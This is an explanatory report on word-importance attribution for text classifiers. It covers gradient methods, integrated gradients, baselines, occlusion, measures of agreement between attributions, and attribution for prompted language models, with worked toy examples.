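# Word-importance attribution for text classifiers

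## What a word-importance score is and what it claims

Word-importance attribution is a family of techniques for explaining a single output of a text classifier, a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes. A classifier might label a film review "positive" or "negative", or an online comment "toxic" or "not toxic". An attribution gives each word of the text a number for how much it contributed to the output. Software usually displays these numbers as a heatmap, with stronger colour behind the higher-scoring words. Saliency map, relevance map and highlight explanation are other names for much the same thing.

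### From words to a label

A neural network computes with numbers, so the software first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up each token's embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers that the network learned in training. The network then mixes the embeddings to produce a new vector for each position, which reflects both the word there and its neighbours. Two designs are common in this literature. An LSTM processes the tokens in order and carries a memory from one to the next. BERT, which *Masked Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes as the most widely used bidirectional encoder, learns by predicting a hidden word from the words on both sides.

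BERT needs a single vector for the whole text to classify it, and developers commonly use the vector at a special marker that opens the input. In the tutorial *Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Classification*, a single linear layer turns that vector into two raw scores, called logits, one for positive and one for negative sentiment. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, which yields probabilities that add up to one. With a logit of 2.3 for positive and 0 for negative, the probability of positive is about 10/(10 + 1), or 0.91. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, also gives the figure 0.91 for its example review, "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy".

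We can't tell from a probability of 0.91 whether "best", "comedy" or the two together produced it. An attribution gives each token a number, producing a list (a₁, …, aₙ) for one chosen output. According to *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021), a positive score means that the token pushed that output up and a negative score means that it pulled it down, though some methods give only magnitudes. The choice of output matters because a word can look important for the logit and negligible for the probability. For example, raising the positive logit's lead from 5 to 7 moves the probability only from 0.993 to 0.999. Some methods also produce a separate number for every dimension of an embedding, which the analyst has to combine into one score per word, for instance by adding them up.

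*Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) gives a toy example, a one-line film review with scores from two methods.

| | The | old | Japanese | movie | Rashomon | is | great |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Method B | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.80 |

In both rows, "great" accounts for nearly all of the prediction. The scores describe only this model's prediction for this sentence. They don't show whether the review is actually positive, and wrong predictions get word scores just as correct ones do.

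### Two ways to put a number on a word

Gradient methods measure how the output would change if a word's embedding moved by a tiny amount. Occlusion measures the effect of a larger change, removing the whole word. The analyst deletes the word or replaces it with a placeholder or another word, then runs the classifier again and records how the output changes.

The two questions can have quite different answers. The effect of slightly shifting a word's embedding predicts the effect of removing the word only if the model is close to linear over the whole distance between the word and its absence. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) points out that the user of a finished model may have no way to tell whether this holds. Both questions also test the classifier on inputs it wasn't meant to handle. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification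 Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) argues that no text corresponds to a slightly shifted embedding, and that deleting a word can turn "It's a masterpiece." into "It's a .", which a model might treat as negative simply because it is broken English.

Harbecke and Alt ran seven methods on a review sentence, "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", which their classifier correctly labelled negative. The word "forced" scored high only under the two methods they designed, which replace a word with likely substitutes. The largest score in the sentence was 1 under deletion and 0.00011 under gradient × input, a common gradient method, so comparisons of raw scores across methods are not meaningful unless the scores are adjusted for scale.

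Sun (2026) includes three other common approaches in an overview in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. LIME masks random subsets of the words, fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs, and uses that model's weights as scores. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average the difference a word makes over many combinations of the other words. Attention weights are numbers that the network itself computes when it mixes information between positions, and researchers still disagreed about whether they explain anything when Jukić and colleagues wrote.

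### What people do with the scores

Debugging is the clearest use of word-importance scores. Classifiers often learn shortcuts, rules that work on the training data but fail on slightly different data. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) collects several cases from earlier research. BERT classifiers trained on film reviews largely ignored the rest of any review that contained a phrase such as "3 out of 10". Toxicity classifiers relied too heavily on words for identity groups. In medical imaging, heatmaps helped to uncover classifiers that had learned to use marks left by doctors. A standard test set will not expose a shortcut if it contains the same pattern as the training data, but a developer can identify the problem by seeing "3 out of 10" highlighted in review after review.

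People also use the scores to decide whether to rely on a particular verdict. Sun's thesis, submitted in July 2026, uses fact-checking as its running example. A model compares a claim with a piece of evidence, and the highlighted tokens might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA". Sun notes that one number per token cannot show that the model matched "Rodney" in the claim with "Rodney" in the evidence, even though that match may have decided the verdict.

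A newer line of work builds attribution into the model. In the company's own account, Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs describe Steerling-8B, a language model trained with masked tokens so that inputs with missing words resemble its training data. An input token's score is the drop in the output's logit when a mask replaces that token. A developer can use the scores to diagnose an unwanted output, then correct it by turning an internal concept up or down, without retraining. Steerling-8B generates text rather than classifying it, but its scores mean the same thing as a classifier's.

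### Right about the model, or convincing to a reader

All of these uses depend on the scores accurately describing the model, but a heatmap can look sensible even when its scores don't. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with reasons that are not the model's reasons.

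In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, the experimenters inserted artificial tokens into film-review sentences, made the label depend only on those tokens, and trained BERT on a mixture of these sentences and ordinary ones. The models scored at least 99.7% on test sets where only the inserted tokens predicted the label, while models trained on ordinary data scored 50%, which is chance. There is therefore little doubt that the first group relied on the inserted tokens. Yet in the simplest version of the test, with one inserted token per short review, gradient × input ranked that token first in only 29% of the sentences. Suppose that in one of the remaining sentences the label is negative and "dull" gets the top score. A reader would readily accept that heatmap, but it would be wrong about which token the model used.

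For the same reason, a comparison with human judgement cannot establish faithfulness. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often measure plausibility by how closely a model's highlights resemble highlights that people drew. By that measure, highlighting "dull" in the planted-token test would have scored well. Jacovi and Goldberg add that a false explanation can even help users. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking heatmaps and would make better decisions, although every heatmap misdescribed the model.

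Measuring faithfulness is harder. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), which covers explanations from large language models, found no agreed metric for it. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail in some cases, because an explanation simplifies what it explains. They want researchers to report degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

### Edits that flip the label and edits that keep it

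One way to test an attribution is to change the text slightly and compute the scores again. The idea comes from attacks on predictions. *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?* (Chen and Ji, 2022) defines an adversarial example as a text in which synonyms replace some of the words, so that the meaning stays the same but the model outputs a different label. Such an edit shows that the prediction is unstable. It would be unsurprising for the scores to change too, since they now explain a different label.

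The other kind of edit changes the scores but not the label. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017; conference version 2019), a study of image classifiers, calls an interpretation fragile if someone can produce an image that looks the same to a person and receives the same predicted label, yet gets a substantially different interpretation. The study also constructs such images. Text needs a looser definition, because a reader can see any change of word. An attribution for a text is fragile if a small edit that preserves the meaning can change the scores substantially while the predicted label stays the same. In this report, "adversarial edit" means a small change chosen to alter either the label or the scores.

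Chen and Ji illustrate both outcomes with a positive film review and a version with synonyms swapped in. Model A changes its label. Model B keeps it, but the most important word changes from "clever" to "cinema". Model C keeps both the label and the important words. Chen and Ji take the shift in model B as a sign of a problem in the model. In a second example, they edit a negative review, and model B then gives it the wrong label based on "cinema". They explicitly set aside whether the attribution method itself can be trusted.

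Much of the literature would instead attribute the problem to the attribution method. Jacovi and Goldberg identify a common assumption that an explanation system is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. Under that assumption, the attribution method is unfaithful for model B. But if model B switched from relying on "clever" to relying on "cinema", the scores from a faithful method had to change too. The change in scores alone doesn't show whether the model's reasoning changed or the method is unfaithful. An unchanged label also doesn't mean an unchanged output, since a fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.55 leaves the label the same.

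### How alike are two attributions?

Whether two attributions are "substantially different" can depend on how the difference is measured. Three measures are common. Spearman correlation compares only the order of the words. With ranks 1 to n and no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a word's two ranks. Pearson correlation compares the scores themselves. It multiplies each word's two deviations from the mean, sums these products, and divides by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared deviations. Both correlations range from −1 to 1, and neither changes if one method's scores are all ten times larger. Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scored words that two attributions have in common.

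Here are three invented attributions for one five-word sentence.

| | This | film | is | surprisingly | clever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Q | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| R | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Counting from the top, the words' ranks are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 in P and 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 in Q. The squared differences are 9, 1, 1, 9 and 0, which add up to 20, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − 120/120 = 0. For the Pearson correlation, both means are 0.3, the products of the deviations add up to 0.40, and each sum of squares is 0.50, which gives 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. P and Q have the same top word but different second words. The same arithmetic for P and R gives nearly the opposite result.

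| Pair | Spearman | Pearson | Top-1 overlap | Top-2 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 0.00 | 0.80 | 100% | 50% |
| P and R | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0% | 100% |

"Clever" has by far the largest score in both P and Q, and only the small scores differ, yet the Spearman correlation between them is zero. The correlation between P and R is close to 1 even though they rank different words first, because swapping first and second place lowers it no more than swapping any other two neighbours.

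The first of these problems is common in practice. For the *Rashomon* review, Kendall's τ, another rank measure, is −0.43, while Pearson is 0.99. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) shows heatmaps of a review sentence in which almost every method highlights "technically", yet the average τ between the methods is 0.01. Jukić and colleagues conclude that researchers should use Pearson. However, a single large score can dominate Pearson, as "clever" does here by contributing 0.36 of the 0.40.

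Top-k overlap avoids the noise among unimportant words. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (2026), which ranks training documents rather than words, prefers it to Spearman partly because the bottom ranks would dominate a Spearman correlation. Ghorbani and colleagues report both measures, and *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* uses the same count to compare a method's top words with the planted ones. But top-k overlap depends on k, and in short sentences chance alone can produce considerable overlap. Two random orderings of five words share 40% of their top two on average, so the 50% for P and Q is little evidence of agreement.

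Pearson correlation is a better measure of agreement than τ, but attribution methods can still disagree when it is used. Jukić and colleagues compared integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a reference input, with a gradient-based estimate of Shapley values. For an LSTM on long film reviews, τ was 0.68 and the Pearson correlation was 0.94. They also compared integrated gradients with DeepLIFT, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on short reviews, τ was 0.10 and the Pearson correlation was only 0.20.

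## Computing scores from gradients

Two gradient methods can give different scores for the same prediction because each depends on choices that a heatmap doesn't show. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that no attribution method is free of assumptions and that researchers should report them with the scores. For a text classifier, the analyst has to choose which output to explain, how to turn each gradient into one number, and how to combine the scores for the pieces of a split word. Integrated gradients also requires a reference input and a number of steps.

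### Choosing the output to explain

A gradient describes how one number responds to the input, but a classifier has a logit and a probability for every class, so the analyst must choose which number to use. Analysts often explain the predicted class, though *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the correct class as the usual choice. If the prediction is wrong, scores for the predicted class help to explain the mistake, while scores for the correct class show what evidence the model had for the right answer.

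Explaining a single logit can make an irrelevant word look important, because softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Suppose "superb" adds 1.5 to the positive logit and subtracts 0.5 from the negative one, while "film" adds 1 to both. Explaining the positive logit gives "superb" a score of 1.5 and "film" a score of 1, even though "film" has no effect on the probabilities because it raises both logits equally. Explaining the positive logit minus the negative logit gives scores of 2 and 0. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) uses a contrast of this kind for language models, the logit of one answer minus the logit of another.

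The probability of a class already depends on how its logit compares with those of the other classes. With two classes, the gradient of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit difference, so both outputs rank the words identically at any given input, but on different scales. The factor p(1 − p) is about 0.083 when the logits differ by 2.3 and about 0.0009 when they differ by 7, so the probability's scores shrink as the model becomes more confident. The two rankings can differ in methods that average gradients over several inputs, because the factor changes from one input to the next.

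With more than two classes, the gradient of a class's probability reflects how that class's logit changes relative to the probability-weighted average of all the logits. That average may hide the difference between two particular classes. An analyst who wants to know why a news classifier chose "business" over "world" should explain the difference between those two logits.

### From a gradient to one number per word

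The analyst first runs the text through the network (the forward pass). The software then applies the chain rule backwards from the chosen output, layer by layer, to the embeddings. It stops there because tokens are discrete vocabulary entries, so a word like "superb" can't be changed by a tiny amount. Ancona and colleagues note that one backward pass covers every input feature, so a longer text needs no extra passes. Each token's gradient has as many numbers as its embedding.

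Saliency is the size of that gradient. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) uses the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. Another common measure, the L2 norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared components. The choice of norm can change how words rank. A word with gradient (0.7, 0.7) ranks above a word with gradient (1, 0) under the L1 norm (1.4 versus 1), but below it under the L2 norm (0.99 versus 1).

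Unlike either norm, gradient × input keeps a sign, because it is the dot product of the embedding and the gradient, which is the sum of their component-by-component products. Here are three invented words with two-dimensional embeddings.

| Word | Embedding | Gradient | Saliency (L2) | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | (2, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| dull | (1, 2) | (−0.6, −0.8) | 1.0 | −2.2 |
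| film | (2, −1.5) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | 0.0 |

A saliency heatmap would colour all three words equally. Ancona and colleagues left saliency out of their comparison because absolute values cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. Saliency measures only how strongly the output responds to small changes in a word's embedding, and the output is as sensitive to "film" as to the other two words.

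A linear model illustrates the difference between sensitivity and contribution. Ancona and colleagues forecast future capital as C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. The gradient is 1.05 for the first and 10 for the second, so an extra pound adds far more capital if it goes into the second. But if someone has put 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second, the first contributes 1,050 to the total and the second only 100. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives these contributions.

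### Putting split words back together

Many tokenizers break less common words into pieces, but a reader usually wants one score for the whole word. Merging the pieces' scores is also necessary for comparing a text with an edited version, because a synonym may break into a different number of pieces. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (Sinha, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tries both averaging the pieces' scores and keeping the score with the largest absolute value, along with its sign. It settles on the second method because scores with opposite signs can partly cancel in an average.

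Suppose a tokenizer splits "unwatchable" into "un", "watch" and "able", with scores of −0.5, 0.3 and −0.1. The average is −0.1, the signed maximum is −0.5 and the sum is −0.3. A one-piece word with a score of −0.4 would look more important than "unwatchable" under the average or the sum, but less important under the signed maximum.

Unlike the other two rules, the sum leaves the total over the whole text unchanged, which matters for methods whose scores are supposed to add up to a specific value. But it can favour long words because they have more pieces.

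### Why multiply by the embedding?

Gradient × input has a precise interpretation as an estimate of what would happen if a word's embedding became zero. Write f(x) for the chosen output on the sentence, eᵢ for the embedding of word i, and gᵢ for the gradient at that word. If the embedding moves by a small amount Δ, a first-order Taylor expansion predicts that the output changes by gᵢ · Δ. Moving the embedding to zero means Δ = −eᵢ, so the predicted change is −gᵢ · eᵢ. The estimated drop in the output is therefore

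f(x) − f(x with eᵢ set to 0) ≈ gᵢ · eᵢ

and the right-hand side is gradient × input.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods*, prove the same result and show that the estimate leaves out the feature's higher-order terms. These terms describe how the slope changes as the feature goes to zero, so they contribute to the actual effect of setting it to zero. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) describes gradient × input as treating the whole network as a linear model. The estimate is exact for a linear model, but in a network the slope at the original input may poorly predict the effect of setting a feature to zero.

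### Saturation

A toy classifier shows how poor a measure of word importance the gradient can be. Each word's embedding is a single number, with 2 for "superb", 2 for "moving" and 0.2 for "film". The classifier adds them to get u and outputs tanh(u), a function that rises steeply around zero and flattens near 1. With all three words present, u is 4.2 and the output is 0.9996. The slope there is 1 − tanh²(4.2), or about 0.0009.

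| | superb | moving | film | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.0018 | 0.0018 | 0.0002 | 0.0038 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.048 | 0.9996 |

Gradient × input gives "superb" a score of about 0.002, although "superb" and "moving" together account for most of the output. The score is low because of saturation, which means the words have already pushed the output onto the flat part of the curve, where small changes make almost no difference. The low score therefore does not show that the word had no effect.

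Removing "superb" lowers the output by 0.024, which is 13 times the estimate but still small. This time, the drop is small because "moving" alone keeps the output high. Removing both words lowers the output to 0.197.

In this example saturation shrinks the scores but doesn't reorder them, because all three words pass through the same tanh and share its slope. Real networks have many such units, and only some are saturated for a given text, so saturation can reorder the scores. Suppose the sentence also contains "Tuesday", which adds 0.01 to the final score without passing through tanh. Gradient × input then gives "Tuesday" 0.01, more than five times the score for "superb". Integrated gradients still gives 0.476 to "superb" and 0.01 to "Tuesday".

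The gradient can be zero for an input that determines the result. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, or saturates. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient × input is also zero, even though x is the only input and has raised the output from 0 to 1. Using the gradient of a logit instead of a probability avoids saturation from the softmax, but not saturation inside the network.

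### Integrated gradients and the completeness check

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to deal with this problem. The method needs a baseline b, a reference input in which the words are absent. It moves in a straight line from b to the sentence x and averages the gradients it meets on the way. For one embedding dimension i, the score is

(xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

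where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the sentence. Adding up the results over a word's embedding dimensions gives the word's score. In the toy classifier, the average slope between u = 0 and u = 4.2 is 0.9996/4.2, or 0.238, and multiplying by 2 gives 0.476 for "superb".

The scores of all the words add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness. As α increases, the output changes at a rate that the chain rule splits into one term per embedding dimension. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating this rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change in the output, and integrating each term separately gives the scores. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of the scores. For example, a word with a score of 0.476 contributes 0.476 to the change in output from the baseline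 to the sentence.

Software replaces the integral with a sum over m steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, though their translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend comparing the sum of the scores with f(x) − f(b) and adding steps if the two differ too much. Their formula takes the gradient at the end of each interval and gives these totals for the toy classifier.

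| Steps | 1 | 5 | 20 | 50 | 300 | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 0.004 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

One step gives the same scores as gradient × input, because it takes the gradient only at the sentence itself. The total improves slowly with more steps because most of the rise happens close to the baseline, where widely spaced points miss it. Taking the gradient in the middle of each interval works much better here, giving a total of 0.999 with five steps.

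A correct total shows only that the arithmetic is accurate. Any smooth path from the baseline to the sentence gives scores with the same total, as Sarpong and Commey explain, but how that total is divided among the words depends on the path. A path that brings in "film" first, then "superb", then "moving" gives them scores of 0.197, 0.778 and 0.024. These again add up to 0.9996, although "superb" and "moving" are interchangeable in the classifier. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only path that always gives interchangeable inputs equal scores.

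Even so, there are reasonable alternatives to the straight line. Shapley values average over every order of adding the inputs, which also treats the inputs alike. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, where the inputs are 1 and 3 and the baseline is zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input with value 1, while Shapley values give each input half. They admit that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

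DeepLIFT is designed to give a similar result without the repeated passes. At each nonlinear unit, it replaces the gradient with the unit's average slope between its baseline value and its actual value. For the toy classifier, that average slope is 0.238, so DeepLIFT and integrated gradients give identical scores. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT approximates integrated gradients well for simple models but fails on LSTMs, whose gates multiply signals together. Sarpong and Commey say attention layers also break the correspondence, which fits the weak agreement that Jukić and colleagues found between the two methods on DistilBERT.

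### Choosing a baseline

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use an embedding of all zeros. They reason that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings, so zero represents a word with no importance. Sinha and colleagues instead use the padding token, which software adds to short texts to bring them up to a standard length. Padding has the advantage of appearing in the classifier's training data.

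Multiplying by xᵢ − bᵢ makes every score depend on the baseline, and Deng and colleagues warn that this understates features close to it. In an image with a black baseline, black pixels score close to zero even when they make up the object to be recognised. The same can happen to a word whose embedding is close to zero or to the padding token's embedding. The argument from training makes zero a sensible default, but a word with a small embedding may still be important in some sentences.

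Here is the toy classifier with different baselines.

| Baseline | superb | moving | film | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.048 | 1.000 |
| "film" kept, the rest zero | 0.401 | 0.401 | 0 | 0.802 |
| "dull" and "tedious" (−2 each), "film" kept | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0 | 1.999 |

"Film" scores exactly zero whenever it also appears in the baseline. The second row shows what the two adjectives add to a bare "film", and the third shows why the review differs from a negative one. All the rows are correct, but a heatmap is hard to interpret without its baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues kept the start and end markers in the baseline for their translation model, so those markers could not receive any attribution.

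Sundararajan and colleagues also advise checking that the model's output for the baseline is close to zero. For a sentiment classifier, the natural neutral point is a logit difference of zero, or a probability of 0.5. Suppose the model gives a text made only of padding a 0.7 probability of being positive, and gives the review 0.95. The review's probability is 0.45 above neutral, but the scores account for only 0.25 of that. The other 0.20 comes from the baseline and doesn't appear in the heatmap. One remedy that Sarpong and Commey describe is to average the scores over many baselines drawn from the training data, which takes correspondingly more computation.

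### Points on the path are not texts

Halfway along the straight line from zero to a sentence, every word's embedding is halved. The network can process these numbers, but no word has an embedding equal to half that of "superb", and training never included such an embedding. Sarpong and Commey point out that the network is extrapolating in such regions, so the training data do not constrain its gradients there.

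Saturation makes this worse. In the toy classifier, the output has already reached 0.970 halfway along the path, so about 97% of the total score comes from the half nearest the baseline, where the inputs look least like the sentence. Integrated gradients therefore relies on the network's behaviour at points far from real text to recover the credit that gradient × input misses.

Discretized integrated gradients replaces the straight-line path with a series of points close to the embeddings of real words, chosen from the neighbours of the original word on the way to the baseline. The path still has to move steadily towards the baseline in every dimension, so the method adjusts the neighbours' embeddings, which leaves the points near real words rather than exactly on them. The words nearest to these points also may not make a sensible sentence. The analyst still has to run the completeness check,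 because large jumps between points make the total less accurate.

Sequential integrated gradients handles one word at a time, moving it from the baseline to its real embedding while all the other words stay as they are. Most of the sentence is therefore intact at every point, although the moving word still passes through embeddings that don't correspond to any word.

Because only one word moves in this variant, completeness means that its scores over all embedding dimensions add up to the output on the full sentence minus the output with that word at the baseline. This sum is the occlusion score for the same replacement. In the toy classifier, "superb" gets 0.024 again, and the three words' scores add up to 0.048 instead of 0.9996. The sequential method keeps the inputs closer to real text, but it can no longer give "superb" and "moving" credit for an effect that either could produce alone.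 If an analyst wants only one unscaled number per word, occlusion gives the same answer without gradients.

### Prompted language models

Many developers now classify text by prompting a decoder-only language model, which predicts each token from the tokens before it. The prompt might contain an instruction, a film review and a request for the review's sentiment, and the model's next token is the answer. An analyst with access to the model's weights can run the same backward pass, but several of the earlier choices change.

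There is no separate output for each class, so the analyst explains the logit of an answer token such as "Negative". Because the competing tokens include the whole vocabulary, not just "Positive", a contrast between the two intended answers is especially useful. If the answer takes several tokens, each one has its own logit. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, compute scores for the next token at each step and combine them across steps, but they warn that noise can accumulate.

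The instruction is part of the input, so it also receives scores. To find out which words of the review mattered, an analyst has to separate them from the rest of the prompt. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) do this in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* when they test scores on film reviews. They zero out the embeddings of the review tokens and leave the rest of the prompt intact, because damaging the words just before the answer could by itself disturb the prediction.

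The baseline can be a second prompt that leads to a different answer. Arora and colleagues adapt gradient × input to this baseline by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the model's internal values on the two prompts. They score internal components of the model, but the same formula works for word embeddings if the prompts line up token by token. A shared instruction then gets a score of zero, as "film" did in the toy classifier, and only the review words can get nonzero scores.

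Saturation makes gradient × input scores too small, but the scores can also be too large in newer language models, because some of their layers multiply two signals that both depend on the input. For example, if the signals are 2x and 3x, the output is 6x². At x = 1, the output is 6 but the gradient is 12, so gradient × input gives 12. This is twice the actual change in output from x = 0, because the product rule counts x once through each signal.

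Jantsch and colleagues modify the backward pass to correct for this. Their method starts with the vector that the model uses to compute the answer token's logit, sends it back through the layers, and takes the dot product of the result with each input embedding. Where the model multiplies two signals, the method gives the route back through each one a weight, and the weights add up to 1. With weights of one half, the example above gives 6. The method is not exactly complete in the attention layers, where Jantsch and colleagues accepted an approximation for stability. In their test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gradient × input was barely better than random scores at identifying important review words.

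Huang and Chan combine the gradient of the answer's logit with the weights and values in the attention layers. Their formula sets negative results to zero, so a word that counted against the answer gets the same score as a word that had no effect. Saliency heatmaps don't identify evidence against the answer either, but they highlight such words instead of leaving them blank.

### What each method costs

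For a text of n tokens and a path of m steps, the number of passes is roughly as follows.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency or gradient × input | 1 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT | 2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | m + 1 | m |
| Sequential integrated gradients | about n × m | about n × m |
| Jantsch and colleagues' method | 1 | 1 |

The extra forward pass for integrated gradients computes the baseline's output for the completeness check. Discretized integrated gradients needs about as many passes as the standard version, plus a search for neighbouring words. Averaging over several baselines multiplies the number of passes by the number of baselines, and explaining every token of a longer answer multiplies the backward passes by the number of tokens. The steps are independent, so software can process many at once if there is enough memory.

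For a 30-token sentence and 50 steps, integrated gradients takes 51 forward and 50 backward passes, and the sequential version takes about 1,500 of each. Occlusion takes no backward passes and 31 forward passes, one for the full sentence and one for each missing token. It therefore often requires less computation than integrated gradients on short texts, but each additional token adds a forward pass, so a 500-token review would need 501.

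## Computing scores by removing or replacing words

Occlusion needs only a classifier's outputs, so it also works on a commercial model whose weights and gradients are private. But there are several ways to remove a word, and they can give the same word quite different scores. The classifier also has to process what is left, so a score may partly reflect how it handles a damaged sentence.

### Leaving out one word at a time

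Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, give the usual formula, which has the name leave-one-out. Write x for the text, x₋ᵢ for the text without word i, and y for the class that the model predicts for the full text. The score is the probability of y with the word minus its probability without the word:

aᵢ = f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ)

If a classifier gives a review a 0.91 probability of being positive, and 0.60 after "best" is removed, then "best" scores 0.31. Both probabilities are for the same class y, even if the removal changes the predicted label. Scoring every word in a text of n words takes n forward passes, plus one for the full text. When the tokenizer splits a word into pieces, the analyst can remove all the pieces together, which avoids the merging rules that gradient scores need.

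The idea is older than its use on neural text classifiers. *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* credits Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, who explained individual classifications this way in 2008, and Zeiler and Fergus, who introduced "occlusion sensitivity" in 2014. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016), Li, Monroe and Jurafsky applied the idea to neural language processing by erasing word-vector dimensions, hidden units and whole words and measuring the effect on the model's decisions.

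Unlike the score above, theirs was the proportional increase in the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability when the word was missing, averaged over the test sentences that contained the word. On this scale, a fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.90 scores 9.5, while a fall from 0.90 to 0.50 scores only 5.6. "Masterpiece" averaged 104 in a bidirectional LSTM and 3.3 in a simpler recurrent network, but part of that gap may come from how confident the two models were initially.

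Li and colleagues also found negative scores useful. "Revelatory" scored −0.90 in "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", a negative review. The lowest possible score is −1, so removing the word eliminated most of the model's error. Because they scored the correct label, a negative score marks a word that pushed the model away from the right answer. If the predicted label is scored instead, a negative score marks a word that made the model's prediction less likely, whether or not that prediction was correct.

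### What takes the word's place

Here are the main ways to remove "masterpiece" from "It's a masterpiece."

| Method | What the classifier receives | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "It's a ." | The effect of cutting the word from the text |
| Padding or unknown-word token | A placeholder after "a" | The effect of swapping the word for that placeholder |
| Mask token | A marker for a hidden word | The effect of hiding the word, if training gave the marker that meaning |
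| Zero embedding | A vector of zeros after "a" | The effect that gradient × input estimates |
| Attention mask | The word, but no other position can read it | The effect of isolating that position |
| Language-model replacement | "It's a classic.", "It's a failure." and so on | The effect of this word compared with others that fit |
| Infill from other texts | Unrelated words after "a" | The effect of swapping the word for real but unrelated text |

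Deletion is the natural choice if someone might cut the word, for instance to see whether a comment would still count as toxic. But deletion also shortens the text and brings the neighbouring words together, which may account for some of the effect. Placeholders keep the length the same, but their names can be misleading. For example, the "zero erasure" in Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, inserts token number zero of BERT's vocabulary, which is the padding token, not a vector of zeros.

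Language-model replacement tries to keep the sentence natural. Kim and colleagues call their version input marginalization, and Harbecke and Alt call theirs occlusion with language modelling. In both, BERT assigns each word w in its vocabulary a probability p(w) of filling the gap. The analyst runs the classifier with each candidate in place and averages the outputs:

f(y | x₋ᵢ) ≈ Σ p(w) · f(y | x with w in position i)

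Harbecke and Alt subtract this average from the original probability. Kim and colleagues first convert both numbers to log-odds, log₂(p/(1 − p)).

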